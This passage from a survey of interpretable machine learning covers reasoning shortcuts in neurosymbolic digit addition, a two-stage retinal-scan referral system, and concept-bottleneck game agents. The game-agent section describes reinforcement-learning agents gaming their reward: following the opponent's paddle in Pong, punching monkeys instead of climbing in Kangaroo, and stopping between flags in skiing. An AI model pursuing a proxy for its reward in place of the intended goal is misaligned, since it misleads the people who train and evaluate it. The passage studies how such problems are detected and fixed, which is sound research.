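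They then added more sums. The pair 0 + 2 = 2 should be enough, since it forces r(2) to be 2 and so fixes the other digits. But with that pair alone, NeurASP stayed at 41.1%. Its accuracy rose to 91.5% when they also added 0 + 3, and to 99.5% with 0 + 4 as well. Training may not find the correct solution even when there is only one, although a system that misreads 2 would now get a training sum wrong.

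Their own method went from 41.1% to 99.5%. However, the rules they print for it specify which digits make up each sum, for instance that a 5 comes from a 2 and a 3. This is close to labelling the digits, so the result is weaker evidence of learning from sums alone.

DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, far below chance, even with all the extra sums. No wrong reading of the digits fits those sums, so its training probably failed for some other reason. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which use degrees of truth instead of true and false, stayed at 19.1%, about what a system would get by calling every digit 0. Reading every digit as 0 would give wrong sums, so this isn't a shortcut either.

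### Predicting when a shortcut exists

It is possible to count the shortcuts before training anything. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as (2, 3), and β(g) the answer that the rules give for it. Let α be a remapping that replaces the true concepts with the ones the network outputs. A remapping fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that fit, minus one for the correct reading. For the four sums, this is 3 − 1 = 2. The count assumes that each input has definite true concepts, that each combination of concepts has one answer, and that the network always replaces the same concepts in the same way.

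The number of shortcuts depends on how much freedom the network has. In one simple task, the input is two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that sees both images together can label each matching pair as either 00 or 11, and each differing pair as either 01 or 10, and the answer will still be right. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to classify each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

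The same restriction removes every shortcut from digit addition if the training data include all pairs. For example, two images of a 7 have the sum 14. The network treats both images the same way, so it must output 7 for each. A network that processed both images together could still swap the two digits, because the sum would not change.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the training sums as a set of equations and look for a second solution. One quick test is to swap two digits in a valid reading. If the equations still hold, a shortcut exists. If no swap works, a shortcut may still exist, because a wrong reading may require three or more digits to change places in a cycle. Their full procedure checks every reading, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

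Most of their analysis covers only readings that use each digit exactly once, so it would miss both shortcuts in the four-sum task. The reading 3, 2, 3 uses the digit 3 twice, and the reading 4, 1, 2 uses the digit 1 for images of both 1 and 3. Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from using a digit twice, so anyone applying the procedure to such a system should use the procedure's option for checking the other readings too.

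In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues published a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts for larger tasks. It is part of rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues explain that the tool assumes the network processes each object separately, because the calculation would otherwise be too large.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving example from the first section, with its rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, has the same structure. If the system treats the two as independent, then

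P(stop) = 1 − (1 − P(pedestrian)) × (1 − P(red light))

Swapping the two probabilities does not change the answer, so no extra picture can rule out the shortcut, even if the training data contain every combination of pedestrians and lights. This differs from the four sums, where adding a well-chosen fifth sum rules out the shortcuts.

The exchange is one of many shortcuts. A pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together all mean "stop". A network that processes the whole picture at once can describe each of these situations as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, and only one is correct.

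Marconato and colleagues point out that this can also undermine formal verification, which is supposed to guarantee how a system behaves. An engineer might prove that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the proof relies on the system's own "pedestrian" detector and that detector responds to red lights, the proof is valid but doesn't establish that the car stops for people.

An additional rule can sometimes break the symmetry. Suppose engineers add a rule that red and green lights never appear together. Calling a pedestrian a red light then contradicts this rule whenever a picture shows both a pedestrian and a green light. This fix requires someone to notice the ambiguity and know a true rule that resolves it. Digit addition has no comparable fix, because changing the rule would mean changing arithmetic.

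### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

A system can also satisfy a rule by never meeting its condition. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 from a set of training images and replaced them with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A system can satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by no longer classifying the rotated images as 9.

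The table includes Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty during training when a network's outputs break a rule, and DeepStochLog, which expresses rules as a grammar with probabilities. The figures are percentages on the test images.

| System | All digits recognised | Upside-down 6 not called a 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
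| LTN | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and LTN nearly always satisfied the rule but learned little or nothing about 6s. Someone who checked only whether the system followed the rule would have preferred Semantic Loss to DeepStochLog. DeepProbLog also had a respectable overall accuracy of 87.2%, although it never recognised a 6.

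The ranking of the systems depends heavily on the task. DeepStochLog did best here but never got above 1% on the four-sum task. Takemura and Inoue's method did well on both tasks, but when they hid the 9s instead of the 6s, it recognised only 65.6% of the 9s, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

### Adding tasks or labels

Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can rule out shortcuts. If the four-sum system also had to predict products, the reading 3, 2, 3 would give 9 instead of 8 for 2 × 4, and the reading 4, 1, 2 would give 4 instead of 6 for 2 × 3. Training it to predict which of the two digits is larger would also rule out both readings. Adding either task requires a second set of answers for the training pairs.

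Researchers have to choose the second task carefully. When the training pairs are 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, adding multiplication doesn't rule out every wrong reading, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly say that it leaves only the correct reading. Multiplication does achieve this in the four-sum task, because 2 appears in two different pairs.

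Labelling some of the concepts directly is more reliable. In theory, a label for the digit 2 is enough to settle the four-sum task, but a flexible network can memorise the few labelled images and treat the rest differently. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, make a few labels go further by using prototypes. Their network f turns each image x into a vector. The prototype c_k for digit k is the average vector of the labelled images of that digit, and the system assigns digits by distance:

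P(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

To classify most 2s as 3s, the network would have to place them closer to the labelled 3 than to the labelled 2, even though they look more like the labelled 2. The approach therefore relies on images of the same concept forming a cluster.

They tested it on a version of digit addition that includes all ten digits but only some pairs of them. DeepProbLog recognised 8% of the digits without help, slightly worse than guessing, and used only about a third of the ten digits in its outputs. With prototypes and one labelled image per digit, it recognised 97%. Training the ordinary network first on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies gave only 64%, and results varied widely between runs.

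Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried three remedies from earlier work. Reconstruction makes the system redraw each image from its concepts. The entropy remedy rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. The partial-label remedy provides a label for every image of a 4 or a 9. The table gives F1 scores for recognising digits, where 1 is perfect.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
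|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes were the only remedy that worked for all three systems, but they had the advantage of a label for each of the ten digits, while the partial labels covered only two digits, although with many more images. Covering every concept makes a big difference. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes had an F1 score of 0.94 when every concept had a labelled example, 0.65 when one had none, and 0.42 when two had none.

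The gain on real driving pictures was much smaller. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 dashcam pictures with 21 yes-or-no concepts each. The F1 score for the concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be partly due to chance. The system used a wider range of concept combinations than before but still got most of them wrong. A street photograph contains many objects, and pictures that share a concept may look very different, so the clusters are probably less tidy than for digits.

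### Redrawing the image

Reconstruction performed badly on its own in that comparison, but in principle it rules out both shortcuts in the four-sum task without any concept labels. Under the reading 3, 2, 3, the system would have to draw both a 2 and a 4 from the symbol "3", so its drawings would be poor. The reading 4, 1, 2 has the same problem with images of 1 and 3.

Redrawing the input from its symbols cannot detect when two symbols have swapped meanings. If "pedestrian" always stands for a red light and "red light" always stands for a pedestrian, the system can still learn to redraw both. This method also needs an extra network to do the drawing, and a whole street is much harder to redraw than a digit.

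Researchers sometimes let the network learn its own symbols, and they work out afterwards what each one means. If the network has only exchanged two symbols, this can fix the error, since someone only needs to swap their names. It cannot repair the reading 3, 2, 3, because the network has already merged 2s and 4s into one symbol.

### Reporting the uncertainty

If none of these remedies is practical, a system can at least report which of its concepts are doubtful. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems do this badly because they are often very confident about concepts they get wrong. In 2024 Marconato and colleagues introduced bears, a method that trains several networks to give correct answers while encouraging them to disagree about the concepts.

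With the four sums, one network might learn the correct reading and two others might learn the two shortcuts. All three would label images of 0 and 1 correctly. For an image of a 2, they would output 2, 3 and 4, and averaging their outputs would give each of those digits a probability of one third. A user could then see that the system can identify a 0 but not a 2, even though no image had a digit label.

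A single network that gives separate probabilities for each image can't easily represent this. Suppose it gave 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each for the first image, and did the same for 3, 2 and 1 for the second. Only three of the nine combinations add up to 5, so the probability of the correct sum would fall to one third. The three separate networks avoid this drop because each adds its own pair of digits, and every pair adds up to 5.

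According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, though training several takes more computing. The uncertainty also shows which concepts are worth labelling. In the researchers' experiments, asking people about the most uncertain concepts corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than standard ways of choosing what to label. A newer method, NeSyDM (2026), trains a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The survey, whose authors include developers of both methods, reports that NeSyDM is at least as good as bears at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

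## Diagnosing eye disease through a map of the retina

Labelling concepts directly is the surest way to stop a network from attaching the wrong meanings to them, but it takes a lot of experts' time. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reduce that time for eye scans. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system from two neural networks. A segmentation network turns a scan into a map that labels the tissue at every point. A referral network then uses only the map, not the scan, to recommend how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

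The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works like ultrasound but measures reflected infrared light. Each scan combines 128 slices into a three-dimensional picture of the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision.

### From scan to map to referral

Ophthalmologists coloured in the tissues by hand on 877 scans, but on only about three slices of each. This took about as much work as colouring in every slice of 21 scans, and it let the segmentation network learn from hundreds of different eyes.

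The map uses 15 labels. Five cover ordinary anatomy, such as the retina and the pigmented layer beneath it. Seven cover signs of disease, including fluid inside the retina, fluid underneath it, and three kinds of detachment of the pigmented layer. The other three mark flaws in the picture, such as the gap left when a patient blinks.

The referral network learned from maps that the segmentation network had made from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. Each map came with a diagnosis and one of four referral decisions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. "Urgent" is for patients with new blood vessels growing beneath the retina, which can quickly destroy their sight.

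As in the sequential bird models, the researchers finished training the first network before training the second, so mistakes about referrals could not change what the labels meant. The referral network also receives one definite label for each point instead of a score, so it can't use extra information encoded in a score's decimals.

Grounding is less certain because the segmentation network takes nine neighbouring slices as input during training, and any label can depend on anything in them. The network might label a doubtful dark patch "fluid" partly because of disease elsewhere in the eye, much as the "yellow wing" detector in the bird audit often responded to the head. That is less likely here because the ophthalmologists drew each label where they saw the tissue. De Fauw and colleagues show examples where the automatic and hand-drawn maps look very similar, but give no overall score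 for their agreement.

### Five maps for one scan

Some parts of a scan are too unclear to identify the tissue confidently, and a map with one label per point doesn't show that uncertainty. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. The five maps agree where the scan is clear and often differ where it isn't. A clinician can play them one after another as a video and see which regions change.

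The researchers also trained five copies of the referral network. Each copy reads all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results. Suppose three maps label a bulge under the retina as a detachment containing new blood vessels, and the other two label it as one containing only clear fluid. If the referral networks give "urgent" a probability of 0.9 for the first label and 0.2 for the second, the average is

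(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.62

The clinician sees a moderately confident recommendation and can find the bulge that caused the uncertainty. The method resembles the group of disagreeing networks used to expose reasoning shortcuts in digit addition, but the five copies here are not trained to disagree, so they could all make the same mistake.

### Comparison with specialists

The researchers tested the system on 997 new patients. They worked out the right referral for each one from later medical records, which neither the system nor the human experts had access to. The experts were four retina specialists and four optometrists, all from Moorfields.

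The system was wrong for 5.5% of patients. Using only the scan, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, a difference from the system too small to show which was better, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to matching the system. The system never recommended "observation only" for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

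De Fauw and colleagues also trained a monolithic network on the same 14,884 scans, with no map in between. Its error rate was the same, 5.5%, so the readable layer did not reduce accuracy, as with the knee x-rays. But the result weakens one of the paper's arguments for the two-stage design, that monolithic networks typically need millions of labelled scans. This one matched the two-stage system with no more referral decisions and no hand-drawn maps.

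### Changing the scanner

The map proved useful with scans from the hospital's other type of scanner, made by Heidelberg. All the training scans had come from a Topcon machine. Heidelberg scans have higher contrast, show the tissue beneath the retina more clearly, and contain 49 slices instead of 128.

The original system got 46.6% of referrals wrong on 116 patients scanned with the Heidelberg machine. The maps showed that the segmentation network had labeled the unfamiliar contrast as extra layers of retina, and its five maps differed greatly from one another. An engineer could tell from this that the referral network was receiving bad maps, and a hospital could use such disagreement as an automatic warning.

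Ophthalmologists then labelled 527 slices from 152 Heidelberg scans. The researchers gave the segmentation network a separate set of opening layers for each machine, then retrained it on these slices and the original 877 scans. They left the referral network unchanged.

| Scanner | Hand-labelled scans used in training | Scans tested | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 Topcon | 997 | 5.5% |
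| Heidelberg | 877 Topcon | 116 | 46.6% |
| Heidelberg | 877 Topcon and 152 Heidelberg | 116 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss | 877 Topcon | 61 | 16.4% |
| Zeiss | 6 Zeiss scans added | 61 | 9.8% |

The 3.4% error rate comes from four mistakes in 116 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, still far below 46.6%. Five retina specialists, who also had photographs and notes, made between two and four mistakes on the same patients. The Zeiss result comes from only a small feasibility test, in which mistakes fell from ten to six.

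The referral network could stay the same because it never sees the scanner's picture. Let x₁ be a Topcon scan of an eye and x₂ a Heidelberg scan of the same eye. The original system computes f(g₁(x₁)), where g₁ is the segmentation network and f is the referral network. Suppose the retrained segmentation network g₂ draws nearly the same map:

g₂(x₂) ≈ g₁(x₁)

Then f(g₂(x₂)) will be close to f(g₁(x₁)), as long as small differences between maps don't change the referral. Everything f learned from nearly 15,000 scans about which patterns of tissue go with which disease carries over. The maps also have to be in the same format, so the researchers stretched the 49-slice maps to the size of the Topcon ones. They did not compare maps of the same eye from both machines, so the evidence that the maps match comes indirectly from the low error rate.

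If the map's labels were the letters A to O and nobody knew what they stood for, f would work just as well. So a module can be replaceable without being interpretable, as long as the values it passes to the next module keep the same meaning. But readable labels made the replacement much easier in practice. Ophthalmologists could draw the correct output for a Heidelberg scan because they know what fluid under the retina looks like. If the first network had passed learned vectors to the second, nobody could have written the correct ones by hand, and the engineers would have needed another way to match the new network to the old one.

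The experiment does not show how much labelling the separation saved. De Fauw and colleagues trained on Heidelberg scans without new referral decisions, but they used another 112 scans from that machine to choose the design of the retrained network. They did not test the monolithic network on the Heidelberg machine or retrain it with a modest number of Heidelberg scans. That network might have adapted with nearly as few labelled scans, though its labels would have been referral decisions, which are slower to confirm because someone has to follow up what happened to each patient.

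### What the map leaves unexplained

A clinician can compare the map with the scan and see which tissues the system found, but not how the referral network weighed them. That network is large and three-dimensional, has no named parts, and takes a map of about 4.5 million points as input. In a bird model, by contrast, a reader can multiply each score by its weight to see why the model chose one species.

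In one case, the system recommended an urgent referral for an 84-year-old man who needed only a routine one. He had geographic atrophy, a slow loss of retinal tissue. The system identified the atrophy but also flagged possible new blood vessels, which led to the urgent recommendation. The map contained a patch of bright material under the retina, which earlier vessel growth can leave behind. That patch probably caused the mistake, but confirming this would require erasing it from the map and running the referral network again. De Fauw and colleagues report no corrections of this kind, so their study doesn't show whether correcting the map would also correct the referral.

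The diagnosis is easier to explain for two conditions, drusen (small deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a film on its surface), because the researchers detected them by measuring how much of each the map contained. Anyone can check that rule, but the system detected these two conditions least well.

The referral network cannot use a sign of disease that the map doesn't label. Apart from the areas marked as diseased, the map gives the whole retina a single label, so it doesn't show whether one of the retina's many layers has become thinner. This matters little for the referrals in the study, as the tie with the monolithic network suggests, but the set of labels would be far from complete for other diseases. De Fauw and colleagues give the example of the nerve fibre layer, where changes can matter in glaucoma and dementia. They also mention inflammation, which varies by degree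 and so doesn't fit a map with one label per point.

They suggest allowing several labels per point or adding channels for continuous properties. Either change would keep more of the scan, but might also let through more of the differences between scanners. The map works across scanners partly because it discards brightness and texture.

### After 2018

Moorfields Eye Hospital said in 2018 that the system still needed clinical trials and regulatory approval. If those succeeded, the hospital could use it for free at all 30 of its sites for the first five years. The work then moved from DeepMind to Google Health. Pearse Keane, the ophthalmologist who led the project at Moorfields, told the British optometrists' association AOP (2019) that the system was like a record-breaking concept car that nobody had yet turned into a vehicle for everyday use.

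Keane told Jones (2025), in *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, that the system had still not reached routine use by February 2025. His reasons had little to do with the design. Someone has to rewrite research code to the standard of a medical device, run studies in different regions, accept legal liability and find a way to charge for the product. Regulators also want evidence for every scanner a product claims to support. Replacing the segmentation network may take only a few hundred labelled slices, but a company would still have to prove that the new version works on each machine.

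HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a later AI system that reads OCT scans. In a randomised trial with 276 patients, the system cut the rate of false referrals from 69.1% to 24.1% without missing a case.

The segmentation network was also useful without the referral network. *Quantitative Analysis of OCT for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration Using Deep Learning* (Moraes, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure tissues in 2,473 eyes at the start of treatment for wet macular degeneration, the form in which new blood vessels leak. Moraes, Fu and colleagues published the measurements for other researchers to use.

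Software can also apply a simple rule to the map. In *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025), Jeffry Hogg, Keane and colleagues used a segmentation system to decide whether wet macular degeneration had become active between two visits. The system measured the fluid on both scans and compared the increase with a threshold, 0.001 cubic millimetres for fluid inside the retina and 0.002 for fluid beneath it. Unlike in the 2018 system, a person can follow every step after the map. The researchers tested the method on 521 pairs of scans from two NHS services. When the system classified the disease as stable, the result was correct 95.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the clinics' own judgements. The researchers had optimised the thresholds, so a clinic that fixed them in advance might not do quite as well.

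Current tools differ in how much they show. *Deep Learning-Based Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Quantification of Retinal Fluid* (2026) evaluates a tool that outlines fluid and other signs of disease on the scan. Experienced graders then corrected the outlines. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (2026) covers software approved for sale in Europe that gives a disease-activity score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no result.

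Keane's group has moved towards a monolithic design. Its RETFound model, published in 2023, learned general patterns from 1.6 million retinal images, and other researchers adapt it to particular diseases. It passes learned vectors between its layers and has no tissue map. According to The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026), more than 100 research groups are building a successor with data from over 65 countries. Training on such varied data is another way to cope with unfamiliar scanners and patients, but it gives clinicians nothing to check between the scan and the answer.

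Direct comparisons of the two designs do not all agree. *iERM* (2023) describes a system for grading the severity of epiretinal membranes. Its two-stage version, which draws a map before it grades, was more accurate than an ordinary one-stage network on the researchers' own data and on two outside datasets. De Fauw and colleagues had found the two designs equally accurate, so whether a map improves accuracy probably depends on the task.

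The choice may also affect who is held responsible for a mistake. Hogg told The Ophthalmologist that there is little case law so far, but that a clinician who receives fluid measurements and decides what to do is responsible for that decision. If the software also recommends a treatment, he thinks more of the liability could fall on its manufacturer.

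## A Pong-playing agent whose concept layer showed what it was following

The eye-scan system makes one recommendation per scan, which can later be checked against medical records, but an agent playing a video game makes thousands of choices, and nobody labels the correct ones. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by letting it try actions and making those that lead to more reward more likely. The agent can then earn a high score for reasons nobody intended. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in Pong.

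In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to score 21 points wins. The agent controls one paddle and a fixed program controls the other. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

### From the screen to an action

Successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, choose an action in three stages:

screen → objects → relations → action

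The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position. The second applies fixed formulas to this list to calculate quantities such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. Like the program steps in the CLEVR system, these formulas contain no learned weights, so training cannot change what "distance" means.

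In the third stage, a small neural network first learns to choose actions from the relations. The researchers then fit a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one number with a threshold. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right on one path through the tree because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Rudin's objection to imitations applies less here, because the tree replaces the network and plays the game itself, though it may still differ from the network.

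Trees depend more on the second stage than networks do. Without the relations, tree agents got worse on six of nine games, while network agents got noticeably worse on only one. A network can subtract one coordinate from another by itself, but a tree needs many questions to approximate the same subtraction.

### Following the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found that the tree for Pong chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed to largely ignore the ball. They then found that the opponent's program moves its paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

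An invented example shows why the score could not reveal this. Heights are in pixels from the top of the screen, and each rule moves the agent's paddle towards the object that the rule follows.

| Situation | Agent's paddle | Opponent's paddle | Ball | Move if following the opponent | Move if following the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 100 | 120 | 122 | Down | Down |
| Opponent has stopped | 100 | 60 | 122 | Up | Down |

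In the ordinary game, both rules give the same move. As long as they do, you can't tell which rule the agent follows from its scores or by watching it play, however many games it plays. Telling the rules apart requires a situation in which the opponent doesn't move with the ball.

The researchers created such situations with two modified versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent invisible, the concept agent did about as badly as an agent that presses buttons at random. So did monolithic agents, which choose an action from the last four frames.

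Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had not revealed the problem with the monolithic agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player, and were compatible with either rule.

### Removing a concept or rewarding one

To fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent without it. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, so the agent had not needed the opponent's position to play well.

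Unlike a correction to a bird model's scores, this change was permanent, and the agent had to learn a new way to play. The researchers did not test whether overwriting a wrong position during a game led to a better move.

They could also use the relations to change the reward:

extra reward = Σ α_g × g

Here g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight the researchers choose. A negative weight on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball penalises the agent for straying from the ball. Agents trained with this penalty did not rely on the opponent, even though the opponent was still on their list of objects. The penalty also sped up early learning, because a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

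In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and punch. With an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the concept agent completed the level every time. Staying to punch is a clearer case of an unintended goal than the behavior in Pong, where the agent still tried to win points but used an unreliable cue. It is also easier to notice, because anyone watching can see that the kangaroo isn't climbing.

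An extra reward can cause new problems. For the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

### Scores on nine games

The table gives average scores after 20 million frames of training. The researchers removed concepts from the "guided" agents and, on some games, also gave them extra rewards.

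| Game | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Monolithic agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
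| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided concept agent did at least as well as the monolithic one on every game except Freeway, where it did very slightly worse. Guidance helped a lot in Skiing and Seaquest but lowered the score in Boxing, where the researchers had removed the objects' previous positions, among other things. A concept that looks unnecessary to a person may still be useful to the agent.

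The monolithic agents were rather weak baselines. These tests used a newer version of the games, which repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. On an older version, with somewhat different settings, the same monolithic design scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix, far more than either concept agent scored on the newer version.

### Making the games easier

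The Pong result led members of the same group to test many more agents on altered games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 games. They made most of the variations easier than the original games, because a drop in score on a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty.

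As a check that the variations really were easier, about 130 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the monolithic agents mostly got much worse. In the Pong variation where the opponent stops, five of six monolithic agents had scored between 5 and 20 points on the original game and fell to between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, uses a more complex network and fell only from 9 to 6.

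The Kangaroo results fit what Delfosse and colleagues had found. One monolithic agent, trained for ten times as long as theirs, scored 13,525 on the ordinary game. Switching off the monkeys and their coconuts made the way to the joey safe, which should have made the game easy for an agent that had learned to climb there. Instead, the same agent scored 0, and none of the other five scored more than 81.

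The concept agents lost about 20% overall, the smallest drop of any type tested. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, their score rose from 30 to 41 when all the cars stopped, while a monolithic agent's fell from 31 to about 8. But the concept agents also did badly on several games with changed rules, so readable inputs did not guarantee that they had learned the intended task.

### Readable inputs and the same shortcut

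Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of input in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They trained each agent with the same algorithm on ordinary Pong, then tested the agents on both altered versions.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary game | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole screen | 21.0 | −4.4 | – |
| The screen with everything but the objects blacked out | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
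| White boxes where the objects are | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| A list of objects and their properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the most readable input did worst. Its input was a list much like the one in the first stage of a SCoBot, though a neural network used the list directly, without the relations or the tree. The agents with masked screens were harder to inspect but mostly kept following the ball.

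Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest this is because image networks combine nearby pixels first. The ball is next to the paddle when it bounces, so the network easily learns to connect the two. In a list, the opponent's height is just as easy to use as the ball's. They conclude that fixing the Pong problem does not require symbols. That seems right for Pong, although none of their masks worked well across all the altered games.

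Hiding the opponent is a less clean test than stopping it. An agent that has always received the opponent's coordinates may fail just because they are missing. If the opponent stops instead, its coordinates remain ordinary values, and only their link with the ball changes.

The drops in score also depend on how researchers run the test. Without randomly repeated actions, the score of one monolithic agent, C51, fell only from 20.8 to 18.0 when the opponent stopped. With them, the score of a C51 agent from the same public collection fell from 5 to −13. So we can't conclude that every monolithic agent follows the opponent, or follows it to the same degree.

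### How much the concept layer contributed

The tree led Delfosse and colleagues to a specific suspicion, which tests on altered games confirmed. Those tests were also the only direct evidence about the monolithic agents, because a tree built for one agent does not describe another.

Behavioural tests can find such problems without a concept layer, but someone has to think of the right test. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end. In Pong, a tester would have had to suspect that the agent was following the opponent's paddle. The group reports that nobody had noticed this problem before, although Pong is a very common test.

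The paddle appeared in the tree because it was on the list of objects. If the researchers had left it out from the start, the concept agent could not have followed it, and they would have had no indication that monolithic agents followed it too.

The list was also unusually trustworthy because Delfosse and colleagues took it from OCAtari, which reads positions from the game's memory instead of recognising objects in the picture. A detector trained on ordinary games could bring the problem back. If the ball flickered out of view, the detector might estimate its height from the opponent's paddle, since the two heights nearly always match. The tree would then appear to follow the ball while the agent still followed the opponent.

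The researchers tested the network version of their agent with simulated detection errors that dropped 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. The agent learned about as well with these errors as without them on every game except Kangaroo. The errors were random, but a detector that relied on the opponent's paddle would make systematic ones.

### Games with more objects

Pong has three moving objects, so it has three pairs to compare. Twenty objects make 190 pairs, and each pair can have several relations. In Seaquest, training took 25 hours with all the concepts and 9 hours after the researchers removed some. The monolithic agent took 11 hours. For Kangaroo, they showed the guided agent only the two objects closest to it. A tree is also much harder to check when hundreds of relations could appear in it.

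Players need information about more than objects. In Ms. Pac-Man they also need the maze, which Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge their concepts don't cover. When Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed the maze, the concept agent's score fell from 3,620 to 90. The score of a monolithic agent whose input included the walls also fell, from 7,225 to 357, so adding the maze to the concepts might not have been enough.

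Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of choosing concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) keeps a concept if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions. This method matched or beat hand-picked sets, but it still needs a list of candidates. It might also struggle with Pong, where either the ball or the opponent's paddle alone is nearly enough to choose the right move in ordinary games. *CDE* (2025) avoids lists made for a single game by using the outlines of objects as concepts.

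*Prism* (2026) puts a concept layer in an agent that plays Go, where the useful patterns are harder to name than a ball or a paddle. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. A concept labelled C16 was active about 15% of the time, and when the researchers replaced the agent's moves at those points with random ones, it won only 51.8% of its games. C16 clearly matters to the agent's play, but someone would still have to work out which kinds of position it stands for.

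## Self-driving systems with and without explicit intermediate outputs

The Pong agent had a reliable list of objects because the researchers read it from the game's memory. A self-driving car has to build its list from sensors while it is moving, and a mistake can kill someone.

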